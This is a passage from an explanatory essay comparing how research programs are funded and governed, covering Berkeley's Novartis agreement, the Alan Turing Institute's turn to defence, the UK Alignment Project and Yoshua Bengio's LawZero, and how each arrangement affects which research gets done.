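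Busch's team did not settle whether the refusal was justified on academic grounds, but it concluded that the agreement had played a part, because the university had treated possible conflicts of interest more strictly for some people involved in the case than for others. A comparison of funded and unfunded professors would have missed this, since Chapela had no Novartis money and didn't change his subject. The team advised Berkeley to avoid contracts that cover whole departments.

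### The Alan Turing Institute and defence

A government that pays an institute's core grant can redirect it more openly than any company can. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, receives £100 million in public money over five years under a 2024 settlement. In July 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, wrote to its chair that the institute should put defence, national security and Britain's own AI capabilities first. He also called for changes in its leadership and said the government might review its longer-term funding in 2026.

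The institute had already begun to concentrate on fewer, larger projects in health, the environment and defence, and had told about 50 people, roughly a tenth of its staff, that they might lose their jobs. It was closing projects on online safety, housing and health inequalities, among others. Staff complained to the Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, partly because they feared that losing public funding would cause the institute to collapse. Jean Innes, the chief executive, announced her resignation that September.

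Kyle's letter cannot have caused closures that managers had planned before it arrived, but it made them harder to reverse and made it riskier to go against the government's wishes in future. The institute entered 2026 with an instruction to put defence first and a possible funding review ahead, so its managers had good reason to comply whatever its researchers preferred.

Online safety research is close to the critical work that companies are suspected of discouraging, but in this case it lost its place at an institute funded mainly by the state. Defence work may include useful safety research, since armed forces need reliable systems, but it can also be secret, which is a problem when other people are supposed to check the evaluations.

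No sponsor at Vector could have written such a letter with the same effect, because a government that supplies the core grant can close the institute, while a company that supplies 1% of revenue can only leave. An institute with several funders can more easily refuse a demand from one of them, provided that they don't all want the same thing.

### The Alignment Project and LawZero

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, announced the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for AI safety research. Its backers included public agencies in Britain and Canada, the charity Schmidt Sciences and two companies, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026. OpenAI promised £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, which had by then reached £27 million. The first round paid for 60 projects in eight countries.

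The institute sets the research questions and runs the competition, and outside researchers submit proposals. OpenAI said its money would fund more projects without changing how the program chose them. Like HEI, the program separates funding from project selection, but less strictly. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, sits on both the project's expert advisory board and OpenAI's board of directors. HEI bars anyone affiliated with a sponsor from its board and committees, so he could not hold an equivalent post there.

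Reserving funds for one subject overcomes the main weakness of pooled fees, which is that a member can shift the money to another kind of research. But the project funds work on keeping advanced systems under human control and acting as their developers intend, which AI companies already study heavily. It largely leaves out bias, labour effects and harms from everyday use.

The government also set that boundary. In February 2025 it renamed the AI Safety Institute and said that the body would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, so the company contributors did not need to argue for excluding those subjects. A government rather than a member also sets the limits of Canada's research program at CIFAR, which receives public money for safety research too.

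The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched LawZero in Montréal in June 2025 as a non-profit organisation, separate from Mila, the institute he had founded, which helped to start it. LawZero relies on philanthropy rather than company fees or a government core grant. Its backers, including Schmidt Sciences, the Future of Life Institute and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, provided about US$30 million. Bengio said that the non-profit form would insulate the work from market and government pressures.

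LawZero does its own research instead of awarding grants. Bengio and his colleagues chose its main project, Scientist AI, a system meant to explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It could act as a check on AI agents that do pursue goals. Companies have no vote at LawZero, and no ministry can rename it. But its agenda rests on one group's view of where the danger lies, and the group must still persuade donors to keep funding it. Schmidt Sciences backs both LawZero and the Alignment Project, which Bengio also advises, so the two are less independent of each other than their legal forms suggest.

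| Program | Who sets the subject | Who selects the projects |
|---|---|---|
| HEI | Its research committee, within a charter on pollution and health | The same committee, with the board's approval |
| IMI | Drug companies, with the board's approval | Independent experts |
| Novartis at Berkeley | Individual professors | Three university and two company representatives |
| Alan Turing Institute | Its managers, under pressure from ministers | Its managers |
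| Alignment Project | A government institute | The same institute, through an open competition |
| LawZero | Its founder and staff | Its founder and staff |

A professor who wanted to study whether a bank's lending system treats borrowers unfairly would have no obvious funder in either of the AI safety programs, because the Alignment Project would probably judge the proposal off topic and LawZero does not run a grant competition. HEI's model could support the study, with banks and their regulator paying jointly and an independent committee choosing the research. However, the car makers joined HEI only after the law already required them to do the research.
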